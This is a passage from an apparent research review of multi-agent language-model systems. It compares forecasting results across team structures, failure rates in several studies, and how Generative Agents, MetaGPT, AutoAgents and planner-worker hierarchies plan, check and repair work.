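The paper counts three of its five predictions as upheld, which is generous. The independent agents behaved as predicted. Debate lowered discrimination as predicted, but did not improve calibration as much as predicted. The prediction for the fixed sequence was that everything would depend on the first stage, which would have fit either a good or a bad result. Agents that had to agree were the worst at discriminating, as predicted, though they also had the largest calibration error.

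Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expected the orchestrator's final calibration step to keep calibration error low, but the error was the second highest of the five. They suggest that uncertainty about how to combine the specialists' reports made the forecasts worse.

The paper's t-tests show no significant difference between any pair of structures, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. Resampling the questions shows a significant difference between the agents that had to agree and three of the other structures, but only before the correction. The paper estimates that confirming this result would take about 400 to 500 questions. Distinguishing the orchestrator from the independent agents would take more than a million because their results were so close.

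Web search was also switched off in the test and every agent had the same market data, so the specialists had no separate evidence to bring back to the orchestrator. Kim and colleagues found that central coordination helped most on financial analysis, where each worker could study something different.

### Where the studies differ

Verification failures make up 23.5% of all failure labels in the Berkeley study, while Pitre and colleagues find at least one failed-recovery label in nearly every failed run. Both findings about checking could be true of the same data, because the first is a share of labels and the second is a share of runs.

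The studies differ on how much structure matters. Cemri and colleagues attribute failures largely to poor organisation and report gains from rewriting roles and changing the order of work. Pitre and colleagues find that team structure mostly changes the way a group fails. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov predicted distinct failures for each structure but could not reliably tell most of the structures apart. The tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. The parts of a program must fit together, so it matters which agent passes what work to which, whereas a forecast or an exam question has one short answer that every agent can attempt in full. The data supporting structure are also thinner than the data against it, since the ChatDev repairs were tested on only 32 programs.

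Both later studies linked agreement among agents to worse results. Groups that converged early did badly in the debates, and the structure that required agents to converge produced the worst forecasts. A team's consensus is therefore poor evidence that its answer is right, particularly when all its agents run on the same model.

### The four designs compared

In the table, (O) marks something researchers observed in recorded runs, and (D) marks something inferred from the published design. Some observations come from only one or two cases.

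The Berkeley data do not include Generative Agents or AutoAgents. The row for Generative Agents is based on its designers' two-day simulation and their interviews with the agents. The row for AutoAgents has the weakest support, because it comes mainly from the published algorithm, prompts and worked examples. The closest measurements are of other systems that assemble teams. *MASLab* traced many of AgentVerse's failures to badly formatted output and found similar problems in MAD and DyLAN. AutoAgents may have the same weakness, because its Planner must write a list of agents that software can read, but nobody has counted how often this fails.

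| Design | Who plans | Who checks | Who may re-plan | Usually repaired | Left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | Each agent, for itself (D) | Each agent, using its own perceptions and memories (D) | Each agent, for its own day (D) | Faults that the environment reports to the agent, such as a burning stove (O) | Memories that the agent fails to retrieve and details it invents (O); plans that do not fit together (O) |
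| MetaGPT | Product Manager, Architect and Project Manager, in turn (D) | The Engineer, by running tests, then the QA Engineer (D) | No agent (D) | Code that crashes or fails its tests (O) | Programs approved after weak checks (O); errors in the requirements or design (D) |
| AutoAgents | The Planner (D) | Two observers before the run (D); no agent is required to check each result (D) | The Action Observer, which can reorder steps or add a check (D) | Roles missing from the first draft (O) | Overlapping roles (O); tools found to be missing during the run (D); wrong results passed on to later steps (D) |
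| Planner-worker hierarchies | An orchestrator, or planners for separate parts (D) | The orchestrator, a judge or an evaluator (D) | The orchestrator or planners; in Anthropic's system, the generator and evaluator, within the specification (D) | Missing workers that others can stand in for (O); code that no longer compiles (O); bugs found by using the program (O) | Answers accepted without enough checking (O); mistakes in the original instructions (O); wrong figures that look plausible (D) |
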